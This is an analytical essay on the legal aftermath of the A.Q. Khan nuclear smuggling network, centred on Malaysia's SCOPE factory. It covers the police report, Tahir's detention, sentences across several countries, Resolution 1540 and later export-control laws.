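The police concluded that SCOPE's managers did not know what they were making. Tinner's precautions support this, since he would have had less reason to hide the drawings from managers who knew. But the police worked for a government led by Abdullah, the owner's father. On 6 February he had promised an inquiry "without fear or favour" and in the same statement had called the parts "generic", according to Dawn's *Malaysia to investigate N-related supply* (2004). Two weeks later the police said much the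 same. The United States was evidently less convinced. In January 2009 it imposed sanctions on SCOPE's general manager and on the chief executive of its parent group. It lifted the sanctions on the chief executive in 2011 after he contested them.

### The police report as a legal defence

The police published their findings on 20 February 2004. Blackford notes that this was the first detailed public account of the network but finds its tone defensive and legalistic. In much of it, the police argue that neither SCOPE nor Malaysia had broken any rule.

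The police said the Atomic Energy Licensing Act had no provision for controlling the kind of components found on the ship. Blackford corrects the police on another point but reports this one without disputing it. If the police were right, the act did not require a licence for the parts, so it made no difference under the act whether SCOPE's managers knew about Libya. The police still devoted much of their report to the managers' innocence, which suggests that they were also worried about Malaysia's reputation.

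The police's conclusion was also narrower than it sounded, because the atomic energy act was the only Malaysian statute they mentioned. They did not discuss whether anyone had made a false customs declaration, or whether Tahir had committed an ordinary crime by deceiving SCOPE. A fraud charge might have been difficult, since SCOPE does not seem to have lost money on the contract, but the police did not explain why they had ruled it out.

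They also reasoned that SCOPE's work on the aluminium was legitimate because the aluminium was uncontrolled. That does not follow, because under the supplier groups' rules a company may sell ordinary aluminium tube freely but needs a licence to export a centrifuge casing machined from it.

The police made a worse argument about the NPT. They said the treaty dealt with uranium, thorium and plutonium and had "no control over nuclear equipments such as centrifuge components". They also said the parts were not among the treaty's listed items, but the treaty has no such list, and Article III.2 covers specially designed equipment as well as nuclear material. Malaysia would have had a better argument if it had relied on the vagueness of that article's wording. Blackford accepts that this vagueness would let a country outside both supplier groups plausibly claim to have kept its commitments, but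 he thinks most states would still have considered the exports improper. At the NPT's review conference in 2000, the parties had called on one another to adopt national rules for transfers of nuclear and dual-use items. That call had no legal force, but it shows that they did not think the treaty concerned only nuclear material.

The police were correct that Malaysia did not belong to the NSG, and that most of the middlemen came from European countries that did. But Malaysia's absence was more than an oversight, because the country was a prominent member of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, and had long criticised the NSG as discriminatory. The police also tried to pass some responsibility to Bikar Metal, saying it should have reported the aluminium to Germany and the IAEA if it was a controlled item. But they themselves said the aluminium was not controlled,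 and the reporting duties they had in mind fall on governments, so a company could not have owed the IAEA a report.

Malaysia had not signed the Additional Protocol, so it had no duty under the protocol to report SCOPE's exports. The police claimed that the protocol would not have applied even if Malaysia had signed it, because the parts were basic components and not complete centrifuges. Blackford points out that this is wrong, since the protocol's second annex clearly covers the parts seized from the ship. The mistake did not change SCOPE's legal position, but it suggested that signing the protocol would not have changed Malaysia's duties.

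### Would a better law have stopped the shipments?

A control list alone would probably not have stopped SCOPE. The police showed photographs of the seized parts to specialists at Malaysia's atomic energy board and its nuclear research institute, who found it hard to confirm that the parts belonged to a centrifuge. The board said they could fit "many industrial or home components". Photographs were a poor test, and the police inventory suggested that the parts belonged together, since three of the nine kinds came in the same quantity, 2,208. But a customs officer looking at a single crate would have had even less evidence.

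As in South Africa, the rule would have worked only if the company applied for a licence. Its managers would not have applied if they believed they were making oil equipment, and would have had good reason not to if they knew the truth. A list would have helped mainly afterwards, when it might have allowed prosecutors to charge whoever had knowingly arranged the exports.

A catch-all control could have stopped the exports, but only if someone had warned the government in time. The CIA and MI6 did not approach the Malaysian police until more than two months after the last shipment left the factory. Without such a control, the government would have had no obvious legal power to stop the exports even if the agencies had come a year earlier. Dutch officials had faced the same problem with the rotor tubes for Pakistan more than 20 years before.

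### Detention without charge

Dawn's *Malaysia silent on fate of middleman* (2004) reported that Malaysia's foreign minister declined to say what would happen to Tahir the day after the police published their report. Abdullah had insisted that there was no wrongdoing and that Tahir would remain free, but he then signed an order for Tahir's arrest under the Internal Security Act, according to the Taipei Times (2004). The act let the government hold a person for two years without charge or trial and renew the detention indefinitely. Courts had no real power to review the renewals, and governments had long used the act against political opponents, according to Human Rights Watch's *In the Name of Security* (2004).

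Tahir's detention began on Friday 28 May 2004. The Taipei Times reported the arrest that weekend, and Dawn reported from the prison camp at Kamunting that he had begun a two-year detention order on the Friday. *ISA detention of Tahir*, by Syed Ibrahim Syed Noh, a campaigner against the act, puts the arrest in June 2004, and some later accounts say 2006, possibly because the order was renewed. An earlier date would confuse detention with questioning, because the police had questioned Tahir in February without charging him, as VOA noted. The statements in the police report therefore date from before his detention.

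The official reasons for detaining Tahir fit badly with that report. Noh Omar, the deputy internal security minister, said that Tahir had exposed Malaysia to possible attack and economic sanctions, and called his activities illegal "at an international level", according to VOA's *Malaysia Arrests Suspected Senior Figure in Nuclear Network* (2004). In May 2008 the home minister, Syed Hamid Albar, told parliament that the network could have led to Malaysia "breaching her obligations" under the NPT, as reported in Malaysiakini's *Tahir's arrest averted economic sanctions*. If, as the police had claimed, the treaty did not cover centrifuge parts, it is hard to see how making them could have breached it. The government had used a narrow reading of the NPT to clear SCOPE and a much broader one to justify detaining Tahir.

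Noh Omar also disclosed that Tahir had arranged for Libyans to receive secret training in Malaysia. The police report had mentioned only Libyan technicians who took courses in Spain. The police may have learned of the Malaysian training after they published the report, but their account of the Malaysian operation was incomplete.

Opposition leaders accused Abdullah of using the Internal Security Act to keep Tahir out of court. Abdullah certainly had a conflict of interest, because a public trial would have raised questions about his son's company. A simpler reason to avoid a trial was that the police had found no offence to charge. Both explanations may be true, and detaining Tahir under the act let the government avoid both problems. A State Department spokesman said Washington was "delighted" with the arrest.

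Tahir remained in detention for four years. During that time, the government denied a report in an opposition party's newspaper that he was back home in Kuala Lumpur, according to Malaysiakini's *Nuclear Tahir still under ISA detention*. The authorities released him on 6 June 2008, according to the Taipei Times (2008), which cited the Malaysian newspaper The Star. He could not go out at night without permission and had to report to the police every week, according to Lanka Business Online. Syed Hamid said that Tahir was no longer a threat and that investigators had learned what they needed. Campaigners quoted by FORUM-ASIA, a human rights organisation, were astonished because the minister had defended the detention in parliament only weeks before.

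Syed Hamid also indicated that Tahir could not leave Malaysia for the time being. That kept him from Lerch's trial in Stuttgart, which opened the same month. In South Africa, there was no trial at which he could testify because the defendants had pleaded guilty. Tahir probably knew more about the Libyan order than anyone except Khan, but none of the courts that sentenced Lerch, the Tinners, Wisser and Geiges heard him in person.

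### Why the network used Malaysia

The usual explanation for the choice of Malaysia is its weak controls. The Nuclear Threat Initiative gives this explanation for Iranian buyers, calling Malaysia an "ideal choice" for them because it largely lacked transshipment controls before the Strategic Trade Act 2010. If weak controls fully explain the choice, better laws should drive such business away. Whether they do is a question that has come up again with AI chips passing through Malaysia.

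In *Exploring the use of 'third countries' in proliferation networks* (2018), Daniel Salisbury tests this view against three cases: Khan's network, Iran's use of Malaysia, and North Korea's use of Malaysia. By a third country, he means one that lies between the supplier and the final user and helps to hide one from the other. He loosely groups the ways networks use such countries. In transshipment, goods pass through a port or free zone without formally entering the country's customs area. In re-export, they enter the customs area and leave again, which may bring them under different rules. Networks can also have goods manufactured or assembled in a third country, as Khan's did in Malaysia and Turkey, but Salisbury considers this less common. He also distinguishes firms that know they are helping a weapons programme from those that do not.

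Salisbury concludes that a country's level of development and a network's personal connections often matter as much as lax regulation. He cites a study of 122 cases of Iranian procurement that gives this some support. Three involved Malaysia, and two more involved both Malaysia and Singapore. The United States had six, Austria five and Spain four, although all three belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. China had 38 and the United Arab Emirates 13. The figures are only a rough test, because countries that enforce their laws well detect more cases, and countries with advanced industries have more goods that Iran wants to buy.

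Arms dealers also continued to use Malaysia after it changed its law. Salisbury cites United Nations findings from 2017, seven years after the Strategic Trade Act, that North Korea's intelligence service was running an arms business from there.

The history of the SCOPE order fits Salisbury's argument well. Tahir had a wife and residency in Malaysia and looked for business there when he visited her family. The country also had a workshop that could do precise machining once Tinner had equipped it, which a poorer country might have lacked. Tahir had first planned to use Turkey, an NSG member, so membership evidently did not deter him. The network also used Tradefin, despite South Africa's stricter law on manufacture.

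Malaysia's weak law probably still lowered the risk of prosecution for the people involved. Meyer, Wisser and Geiges all faced criminal charges in South Africa over the piping, but the Malaysian police could not name an offence that anyone at SCOPE had committed. This difference appeared only after the network was exposed, because neither country had noticed the work while it was under way.

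## Who was punished, and what explains the light sentences?

German, Swiss and South African courts convicted six people over the Libyan order, and none of them went to prison after sentencing. The table lists these six, along with three men convicted of supplying Pakistan and five others with no known conviction. A dash means there is no reliable figure.

| Person | Country | Charge or accusation | Outcome | Time in custody |
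|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ernst Piffl | Germany | Exporting centrifuge tubes to Pakistan | 3 years 9 months; fine of 432,000 marks | — |
| V. | Germany | Exports to Pakistan's nuclear programme | 7 years 3 months | — |
| Gotthard Lerch | Germany | Helping to supply piping for Libya's plant | 5½ years; payment of €3.5 million | At least 22 months, before trial |
| Urs Tinner | Switzerland | Promoting the manufacture of nuclear weapons | 50 months | About 50 months, before trial |
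| Marco Tinner | Switzerland | Same | 41 months | More than 40 months, before trial |
| Friedrich Tinner | Switzerland | Same | 24 months, suspended | Nearly 5 months |
| Gerhard Wisser | South Africa | Making Libya's piping; exports to Pakistan; forgery | 18 years, suspended; 3 years' house arrest; forfeiture of €2.8 million and 6 million rand | About 2 months |
| Daniel Geiges | South Africa | Five counts, under a plea agreement | 13 years, suspended; forfeiture | About 2 months |
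| Johan Meyer | South Africa | Making Libya's piping | Charges withdrawn in return for testimony | 6 days |
| B.S.A. Tahir | Malaysia | No charge | Detention under the Internal Security Act | 4 years |
| Henk Slebos | Netherlands | Unlicensed exports to Pakistan | 18 months, 6 of them suspended; fines of €135,000 | — |
| Peter Griffin | Britain | No charge | Investigations closed | None known |
| Selim Alguadis | Turkey | Allegedly supplying electrical equipment to Libya | Under investigation in 2007 | — |
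| A.Q. Khan | Pakistan | No charge | Pardon | About 5 years' house arrest |

Among those whose time in custody is known, Urs Tinner, Tahir and Marco Tinner were held longest, all three before a conviction or without one. Time magazine reported that by September 2011 nobody associated with the network was still in prison.

Few people were charged. Breivik and Toft counted about fifteen in eight countries by February 2007, although the head of the IAEA had said a year earlier that the network involved 30 companies in 30 countries. In Japan, one of the eight, four executives of the machinery maker Mitutoyo pleaded guilty in December 2006 to illegally exporting equipment to Malaysia.

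### Henk Slebos and the Dutch warnings

Henk Slebos, a Dutch metallurgist, studied with Khan at Delft in the 1960s and considered himself Khan's best friend. In the mid-1970s he worked for a firm that did explosive welding for Urenco's Dutch branch. His boss, Nico Zondag, told investigators that Slebos had met a former fellow student from Pakistan at a nuclear trade fair in October 1975. The Dutch security service considered looking into Slebos but decided against it, according to government papers quoted in *Project Butter Factory* (Slijper, 2007), a study by a Dutch campaigner against the arms trade. Zondag also says he warned Urenco's security staff that Slebos was planning to fly to Pakistan with drawings of centrifuge parts, and he remembers them asking why he didn't go along and grab the suitcase.

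For years Dutch ministries could do little more than send Slebos warnings, because his goods were not on any control list and the country had no catch-all control. He also arranged the sale of the rotor tubes that Dutch officials had asked two companies not to supply, but he was not tried when that case came to court in 1984. The case failed because nobody could prove that the tubes had been developed specifically for centrifuges (Slijper 2005, *Key Khan network middleman convicted*).

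Customs caught him in October 1983 with an American oscilloscope, an instrument for measuring electrical signals, bound for Pakistan through the United Arab Emirates. The oscilloscope was on the control list, and officials had warned him that he needed a licence. He told the court that he had regularly supplied Khan's project since 1977, but described it as a laboratory to enrich fuel for a reactor in Karachi. The court sentenced him to a year in prison. In 1986 an appeal court reduced this to a suspended six months and a fine of 20,000 guilders, about €9,000, because he had no criminal record and prosecutors had not proved that he intended a nuclear use.

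His business continued, and in the 1990s his firms sent Pakistan about one shipment a week. In 2001 Piffl, by then an informant, helped German intelligence uncover an order Slebos was to ship to an institute linked to Khan's laboratory. The Dutch economics ministry forbade the export under its catch-all power, and several countries' intelligence services helped intercept the goods. Slijper says that the Dutch authorities pursued a criminal case only after Germany and the United States asked them to.

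The prosecution then lost evidence through a mistake during the searches of 13 April 2004. Two Dutch intelligence officers were present at Slebos's office, and one looked through his binders for air-freight documents. The examining magistrate later testified that he had refused to let them search, while the prosecutor believed he had agreed to their presence as experts. Rechtbank Alkmaar (2005), the district court's judgment against a former employee of Slebos, calls it embarrassing that a misunderstanding had caused such a serious breach of procedure. The court still allowed the prosecution to proceed. But in Slebos's own case it excluded evidence from the searches, according to Bauer and Wetter, who misdate the searches to 2001. The raid had also turned up signs of an earlier delivery of thousands of steel balls matching a Urenco centrifuge design, they add, but prosecutors never charged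 him over that delivery.

Slebos was also acquitted on a charge about pivot bearings. He apparently did not dispute that he had exported them, but the court could not establish that the government had told him promptly of the ban. According to the employee's indictment, the ministry issued its orders on bearings in December 2001 and January 2002, and the first shipment followed in mid-February. Even after three decades of warnings, the charge therefore depended on proof that a letter had reached him within a few weeks.

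In December 2005 the court convicted Slebos over other goods and sentenced him to a year, with eight months suspended. Prosecutors had asked for 18 months, according to Dawn. In January 2009 the Amsterdam appeal court raised his sentence to 18 months, with six suspended. Stop Wapenhandel's *Sentence for key AQ Khan middleman marks decades of failed Dutch export* (2009) called this his first prison sentence, although he had received one in 1985 and avoided it on appeal.

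### Britain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates

Peter Griffin sold equipment to Pakistan for about two decades. He has said that he sold everything that could legally be sold, and Time reports that he could not be prosecuted because British customs had approved his sales. He denies knowing that he was working on enrichment technology and denies any part in the network's sales to other countries. Tahir told the Malaysian police that Gulf Technical Industries, the Dubai company Griffin owned with his son Paul, was an important intermediary for precision machinery. Britain and the United Arab Emirates investigated the company and its owners, and closed their inquiries without a prosecution. Griffin also won damages from a London newspaper over a claim that Malaysia had found him guilty.

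When Breivik and Toft wrote, Britain had held only one trial connected with the network. Abu Siddiqui, who had illegally exported metallurgical equipment to Pakistan, received a suspended sentence and a small fine. Breivik and Toft do not list the United Arab Emirates among the countries that had made arrests or brought prosecutions, even though the network ran its shipping and much of its banking through Dubai.

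Tahir named two engineers in Turkey who had allegedly supplied Libya. One, Gunas Jireh, died in 2004 before any investigation began. The other, Selim Alguadis, the president of an electronics company, was under investigation in early 2007 along with two of his employees. They faced up to 20 years in prison if convicted. Whatever came of that inquiry, Time's report means Alguadis was not in prison in September 2011.

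### Khan's pardon

Pakistan never charged Khan. He received a conditional pardon within a day of his televised confession in February 2004, then stayed under house arrest in one of his homes in Islamabad. From July 2007 he could see friends and visit relatives, and in 2009 the government lifted the remaining restrictions on his movements inside Pakistan. He kept his fortune, which reportedly included a hotel in Mali and a villa on the Caspian Sea. Investigators questioned between 11 and 25 employees of his laboratory and held most of them for some weeks, but Pakistan prosecuted none of them.

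The official explanation was that putting a national hero on trial could cause an uprising. Slijper thinks a trial might also have discredited leading figures in Pakistan's government and army, and many people abroad. Khan also had some protection of his own. In October 2006 his daughter Dina said that relatives outside Pakistan had his written account of events and would release it only if he were killed or disappeared.

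### The American sanctions of January 2009

Five years after Khan's confession, the United States punished some people whom the courts had not convicted. The State Department's *Designation of A.Q. Khan and Associates for Proliferation Activities* (2009) announced sanctions on 13 people and three companies after a multi-year review. The 13 included Khan, Tahir, Alguadis, both Griffins and two Malaysians linked to SCOPE. Of the 13, only Lerch, Wisser and Geiges are known to have been convicted by then.

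The measures were mostly commercial. The American government would not buy from those listed, its export bank would not finance American exports to them, and for two years nobody could import their products into the United States. Under a separate order, the government froze any property that ten of the 13 had within American jurisdiction. These penalties could seriously hurt an international trader, but would have had little effect on a retired engineer with no American business.

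Putting someone on a sanctions list requires much less proof than convicting them of a crime. According to the State Department's formal notice, *Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2009), officials could freeze the property of people whose activities merely "pose a risk of materially contributing" to proliferation. They decided this without a trial, so being listed does not show that Griffin or anyone else committed a crime. They could also lift sanctions, as they did for Tahir in December 2019 (State Department, 2019).

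The Tinners were not on the list. Two of the three were still in or near pre-trial detention in Switzerland at the time, but Lerch and Wisser were listed despite their own recent prosecutions, so the family's work for the CIA is the more likely reason. Slebos was also missing, perhaps because his known exports went to Pakistan, while the announcement focused on Iran, Libya and North Korea.

### Five explanations

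All six convictions over the Libyan order came from plea agreements. The German and Swiss prosecutors settled because they doubted they could prove their full case at trial, and Time reports similar doubts in South Africa. The difficulty of proving the cases therefore helps explain the light sentences, along with weak laws.

The lack of any offence to charge explains the outcome in Malaysia, where the police could name no law that Tahir or SCOPE had broken. It also explains why the Dutch ministries could only warn Slebos before 1983 and, if Time is right about British customs, it explains Griffin's case. But it doesn't explain the sentences in the six convictions, because Germany, Switzerland and South Africa had laws that covered the conduct.

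Low maximum penalties explain very little of the leniency. The old German maximum was only three years, but the court that convicted Albrecht Migule sentenced him to less than a quarter of that. Lerch received five and a half years out of a possible 15. Urs Tinner's 50 months were well under the Swiss maximum of ten years for a single offence. In South Africa, the court gave Wisser and Geiges long terms but suspended all of them. Higher maximums may have made some defendants more willing to plead guilty, but prosecutors with weak evidence still had to offer them mild sentences.

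Proof of intent mattered more, particularly in the Netherlands. Bauer and Wetter distinguish intending to break export law from intending to help a weapons programme. Slebos clearly intended to break export law, since he had been told that he needed a licence for the oscilloscope. The appeal court reduced his sentence partly because prosecutors had not proved that he intended to help a weapons programme. The difficulty of proving intent also helped the Tinners, who disputed when they had understood the purpose of the order, and anyone who tried to prosecute SCOPE's managers would have faced it too.

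When prosecutors cannot prove that an exporter knew how a product would be used, they can sometimes charge a different offence. Bauer and Wetter describe a Swedish case from 1999, in which a student who ran a pizzeria had sent his cousin in Iran an electrical switch that can trigger a nuclear weapon. Nobody could prove that he knew about this use, so the prosecutor charged him with smuggling and with forging the end-user certificate. He received four months. The sentence in such a case reflects the forgery more than the danger of the export.

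The difficulty of proving intent cannot explain the treatment of people who admitted what they had done. Khan confessed on television, and Meyer said he had known that his piping was for a nuclear plant. Meyer went free because prosecutors needed his testimony.

The difficulty of getting evidence from abroad best explains Lerch's light sentence, and it also weakened the Swiss case. Governments shared little with one another. Even the IAEA and the United States ran separate investigations, because American officials feared that the agency's member states would leak secrets. This difficulty explains less in South Africa, where the police had the equipment, the drawings and Meyer. It doesn't explain Slebos's sentence, because his papers were in his own office and the Dutch case began with a tip from foreign governments.

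Intelligence services withheld some of that evidence. American and British agencies were reluctant to share information with Lerch's prosecutors, and the Swiss government destroyed the Tinner files after pressure from Washington. In South Africa, according to Time, the United States would provide expert help only if the trial was held behind closed doors, which South African law did not allow. The protection of intelligence operations therefore contributed to all three sets of plea agreements, although it weakened the prosecution most in Switzerland. In Slebos's last trial, intelligence officers damaged the case by involving themselves too eagerly in it, rather than by protecting their operations.

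Pakistan pardoned Khan for political reasons, and none of the five explanations accounts for the pardon. The government had his confession, his staff and his laboratory's records, so it could have tried him if its leaders had wanted to.

For the others, problems of evidence explain the light sentences better than the wording of the law does. V. received the longest unsuspended prison term in the table, and Piffl received nearly four years. In both cases, German investigators had found the proof in Germany. Where prosecutors depended on foreign governments and secret sources for evidence, severe laws did little to increase the time anyone spent in prison.

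### Was it worth sparing the informants?

Defenders of the intelligence agencies can reply that prison sentences are a poor measure of success, and that stopping Libya's nuclear weapons program justified a few light ones. Courts had convicted some of Khan's suppliers in the 1980s and 1990s, and his sales continued. The network collapsed only after American intelligence had penetrated it and made the seizure on the BBC China possible. Urs Tinner said in a 2009 television interview that, with American help, he had sabotaged equipment bound for Libya and had tipped off the authorities about a delivery. He had good reason to exaggerate, and the destroyed files might have shown whether he did. Defenders can also argue that agencies will find it harder to recruit new informants if they let existing ones go to prison.

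Critics answer that the agencies waited far too long. Breivik and Toft report that Dutch intelligence was already watching Khan in the early 1970s and that American officials persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had pressed the Netherlands not to arrest Khan and, in 1985, not to summon him to court again. In February 2005, the Dutch government had denied any CIA role, according to Kernenergie in Nederland, a Dutch website on the history of nuclear energy. An official inquiry, the Rijksarchiefinspectie's *rapportage vermissing strafdossier a.khan* (2005), confirmed that the court file, which might help settle the matter, has disappeared.

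If Lubbers is right, the early delay mattered because an arrest before the end of 1975 might have kept the centrifuge designs from reaching Pakistan. Khan travelled to the Netherlands repeatedly in the 1980s, and intelligence officials later said that the CIA had let him do so to learn about his methods and contacts. Pakistan already had the designs by then, but an arrest could still have stopped him from offering them to Iran in 1987. The United States also needed Pakistan as an ally during the Soviet war in Afghanistan, which gave it another motive to leave him alone. Slijper, one of the harshest critics, admits that it is hard to tell deliberate tolerance from poor cooperation between governments.

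The agencies have a better case for the years after 2000, when watching the network helped them trace its contacts and intercept the shipment. But Libya received its nuclear weapon design during that period. Investigators could later recover centrifuge parts but could not account for every copy of a design, so the agencies' case is stronger for hardware than for designs.

Neither argument justifies withholding evidence once the network had collapsed. Agencies still had sources and methods to protect after 2003, but their secrecy also benefited Lerch, who is not known to have been an informant. South Africa also let a guilty man, Meyer, go free, but its prosecutors got his testimony against Wisser and Geiges in return. By contrast, protecting the Tinners deprived Swiss prosecutors of most of their files.

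## Did the reforms after 2004 close the gaps?

The reforms closed many gaps in written law but far fewer in enforcement. On 28 April 2004, less than three months after Khan's televised confession, the UN Security Council ordered every state to control exports that could contribute to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates and Pakistan have passed export control laws since then. But a survey published 20 years later found comprehensive export laws in only 76 of 200 countries and territories. Iran and North Korea have also kept buying abroad. No network as large as Khan's has come to light since 2004, but the reforms are only one possible reason.

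### What Resolution 1540 requires

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) imposes three main duties on states. They must not support any non-state actor that tries to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the missiles to deliver them. They must have laws that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring, transferring or using such weapons, and from attempting, assisting or financing any of this. They must also have controls over "related materials", which include equipment and technology.

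The third paragraph of UN Security Council Resolution 1540 would matter most in a case like Khan's. The second covers weapons, and machining centrifuge casings does not clearly count as making one. It also applies only to people acting without a state's lawful authority, so if Pakistan's generals approved the sales to Iran, Khan could have argued that it did not cover him. The third paragraph is not limited to such people. It requires states to control the export, re-export, transit and transshipment of weapons-related goods, along with the related financing and transport. States must also combat illicit brokering, check end-users and penalise violations.

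The resolution defines related materials as those covered by "relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements" or by national control lists. Two months earlier, Malaysia's police had argued that Malaysia did not belong to the NSG. The resolution greatly weakened that argument, because the supplier groups' lists already included purpose-made centrifuge parts and the resolution bound every state, including those outside the groups. But it does not name the groups, so a reluctant government could still dispute which arrangements are relevant.

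The resolution requires national laws to be "appropriate" and "effective" but does not define either word. It sets no minimum penalty and lets states choose between criminal and civil penalties, so a government could punish an illegal export with only a fine. It encourages states to draw up control lists but does not require them to, and it does not mention catch-all controls. States must account for sensitive items during production but need not license the manufacturer. South Africa's law was stricter than this in 2000, and Tradefin still built the piping for Libya's plant without anyone noticing.

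### Why the Council used Chapter VII

Chapter VII of the UN Charter lets the Security Council issue binding orders once it has identified a threat to international peace. The Council declared the spread of these weapons such a threat, which let it set rules for all states, according to a briefing on the resolution by Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute. A treaty would probably have taken years to negotiate and would have bound only the countries that joined it. Pakistan, for example, had stayed out of the NPT for more than 30 years.

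The Council generally uses Chapter VII against a particular government or in a particular conflict. Resolution 1540 instead required every country to pass certain kinds of law, with no end date. The Council had done something similar only once before, in a 2001 resolution on terrorism. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, governments and observers questioned during the negotiations whether the Council should legislate at all. They also asked why the draft did not mention disarmament, and whether it would legitimise some states having these weapons and not others. The Council's five permanent members are also the five countries the NPT allows to have nuclear weapons, so they were ordering other countries to police a technology they kept themselves.

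The final text met some of these concerns. It states that nothing in it changes the rights and obligations of parties to the NPT, and it calls on states to carry out their disarmament treaties in full. The Council, which then included Pakistan, adopted it unanimously. The Acronym Institute notes that some distrust remained, and suggests that it may have come more from how the Council negotiated the text than from the text itself.

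This distrust matters because the Council depends on national officials to enforce the rules. A government that regards export controls as a way for rich countries to protect their industries has little reason to pay for inspectors. As recently as March 2026, China's ambassador endorsed the resolution at a Council meeting but repeated his country's opposition to the "abuse of export controls" in the name of non-proliferation, according to Xinhua's *China calls for global cooperation on non-proliferation* (2026).

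The resolution also had causes besides the Khan affair. Negotiations began in late 2003, before Khan confessed, and the text particularly emphasizes terrorists. This may explain why its rules on weapons in private hands are firmer than its rules on machine parts sold to governments.

### Reports to the 1540 Committee

The Council set up a committee of its own members, initially for two years, to follow the resolution's progress. It has since extended the committee's mandate several times, most recently in 2022 for ten years. The 1540 Committee (2025) reported that 185 of the UN's 193 members had described their laws to it at least once. The other eight had never done so, although the resolution asked for first reports within six months. Only 39 states had sent the committee a voluntary plan for carrying out the resolution.

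A government can report that it has no export law, so 185 reports do not mean 185 working systems. The committee's experts record each state's measures, requirement by requirement, in a table called a matrix. A matrix can show that a country has a law on transit, but the 1540 Committee's *1540 Matrices* says the tables are "not a tool for measuring compliance". The committee cannot punish a state with a weak law. It can advise the state and put it in touch with others that offer help. In the year to October 2025, it received five requests for assistance.

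The committee completed its latest comprehensive review in 2022, and the next is due by December 2027. In March 2026 it had only six of its nine experts and no chair, because the Council had not agreed on who should chair its committees, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). The United States wanted the experts to have more freedom, while Russia wanted the committee to direct them strictly. Any member can block a proposal from the experts, and the United States complained that one member's opposition had kept the experts from attending regional meetings. The committee approved its first guide to national export controls only in 2025, 21 years after the Council made such controls compulsory.

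### What the Peddling Peril Index measures

No official body grades national controls, so an American research institute has tried to. *The Peddling Peril Index (PPI) 2023/2024* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2024) scores 200 countries, territories and other entities on 104 indicators, using information from 2022 and 2023. The indicators fall under five headings, and the maximum score is 1,300 points.

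| Heading | Share of available points that all countries together achieved |
|---|---|
| Legislation | 63% |
| International commitment | 58% |
| Ability to monitor and detect trade | 54% |
| Adequacy of enforcement | 42% |
| Ability to prevent the financing of proliferation | 30% |

The average score was 579, up from 546 in the 2021 edition. Twenty countries passed 1,000 points, compared with six in 2021. The highest score was 1,083 and the lowest was minus 188. But 121 of the 200 received less than half the points, and 64 received less than a third.

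Progress on basic legislation was slower. A country counted as having comprehensive export laws if it controlled both specifically nuclear goods and dual-use ones. Seventy-six countries did, and Morocco was the only addition since 2021. By this measure, well over half of the world's export control systems did not meet a basic requirement of Resolution 1540 two decades after the Council passed it. Some of the countries without such laws make little that a weapons programme would want, but goods can pass through their ports.

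The scores depend on the institute's choice of indicators and weights, so the gap they show between legislation and enforcement is only approximate. Countries also earn points for their procedures and international commitments, which are easier to observe than the shipments they have missed. Several governments sent the institute extra information for the latest edition, so part of the increase may reflect better records. Even a high score does not guarantee that a country's controls will work. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2023), in *A Strategic Challenge*, found that Russia's efforts to buy restricted goods after its invasion of Ukraine had exposed weaknesses in countries with strong controls.

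### Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act

Malaysia's parliament passed the Strategic Trade Act in April 2010, six years after the police cleared SCOPE, the factory that made centrifuge parts for Libya. As written, the act addresses most of the six questions that decided what happened to a supplier.

The act requires a permit to export goods on an official list, which draws on the lists of the supplier groups that Malaysia had never joined. SCOPE's casings would therefore have needed a permit. A catch-all control covers unlisted goods if the exporter knows or has reason to suspect that they will be used in weapons of mass destruction. Even with both rules in place, SCOPE's purchase of 300 tonnes of ordinary aluminium would still have aroused no suspicion.

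Malaysia's 2010 act also covers transit, transshipment and brokering, and applies to some conduct outside the country. This would have made the largest difference to Tahir, whom the government detained without charge in 2004, because prosecutors could at least have put him on trial.

The penalties depend heavily on intent. SCOPE's managers, who apparently thought they were making parts for the oil industry, would have faced much lighter penalties than someone who knew the parts were for Libya. For deliberate violations, the act as passed set penalties that few countries have exceeded for illegal exports. It allowed the death penalty if someone died as a result, long prison terms, and fines for companies that could exceed the 13 million ringgit SCOPE was to receive for the whole contract.

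Detection is still the weakest point. The act gives the authorities a clear power to stop a shipment, but they will only know about it if someone applies for a permit, recognises the goods or passes on a warning.

It is unclear how many people Malaysia has prosecuted under the act, so its severe penalties are a poor guide to the risk a smuggler faces. The government has continued to use the act for new purposes, including a 2025 permit rule for AI chips.

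### The Emirates and Pakistan

The United Arab Emirates passed a federal law on controlled goods in 2007 and replaced it in 2021. The law covers goods that are only passing through the country, an important change for a state whose free zones had handled nearly all of the Libyan order. It is harder to enforce than Malaysia's law, because a Malaysian inspector can visit a factory, while an official in Dubai has to pick out a few suspicious crates from an enormous volume of legal re-exports. The Emirates has also supported stricter enforcement through diplomacy, though this is easier than securing convictions. *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile* (Arab News, 2026) reports that in June 2026 it joined Western and other Arab states in urging every UN member to enforce the recently restored sanctions on Iran.

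Pakistan acted sooner, passing its export control act in September 2004. The act covers goods and technology for nuclear and biological weapons and their delivery systems. It allows up to 14 years in prison, close to the German maximum of 15, but it could not be used against Khan because he had already been pardoned.

A licensing law was also a poor remedy for what had gone wrong in Pakistan, because a new offence could have restrained Khan only if someone outside his laboratory had been willing and able to check its shipments. The most important change was therefore to control the laboratory itself, which the army does largely in secret.

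In October 2026 an IAEA team praised Pakistan's arrangements for guarding civilian nuclear sites, after its first such mission to the country. The Indian broadcaster NDTV contrasted this with the Khan scandal, but the team's findings do not show whether Pakistan could stop another illicit sale of centrifuges. The team reviewed the physical protection of nuclear material and facilities, and it did not visit weapons sites.

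### The Proliferation Security Initiative

In May 2003 President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative, in which governments promise to help one another stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction and related goods. It has no treaty and creates no new legal powers, so members agree to use the powers they already have, for example by searching a ship in their own ports. Resolution 1540 did not add any powers either, since it calls for cooperation against trafficking only within existing national and international law.

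The initiative's most famous success is the BBC China, whose cargo American and Italian authorities seized about four months after Bush's announcement. Blackford credits the initiative with helping to intercept the shipment, but adds in a footnote that American officials gave conflicting accounts of whether the initiative was involved. He cites a 2005 Arms Control Today article headlined "Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented".

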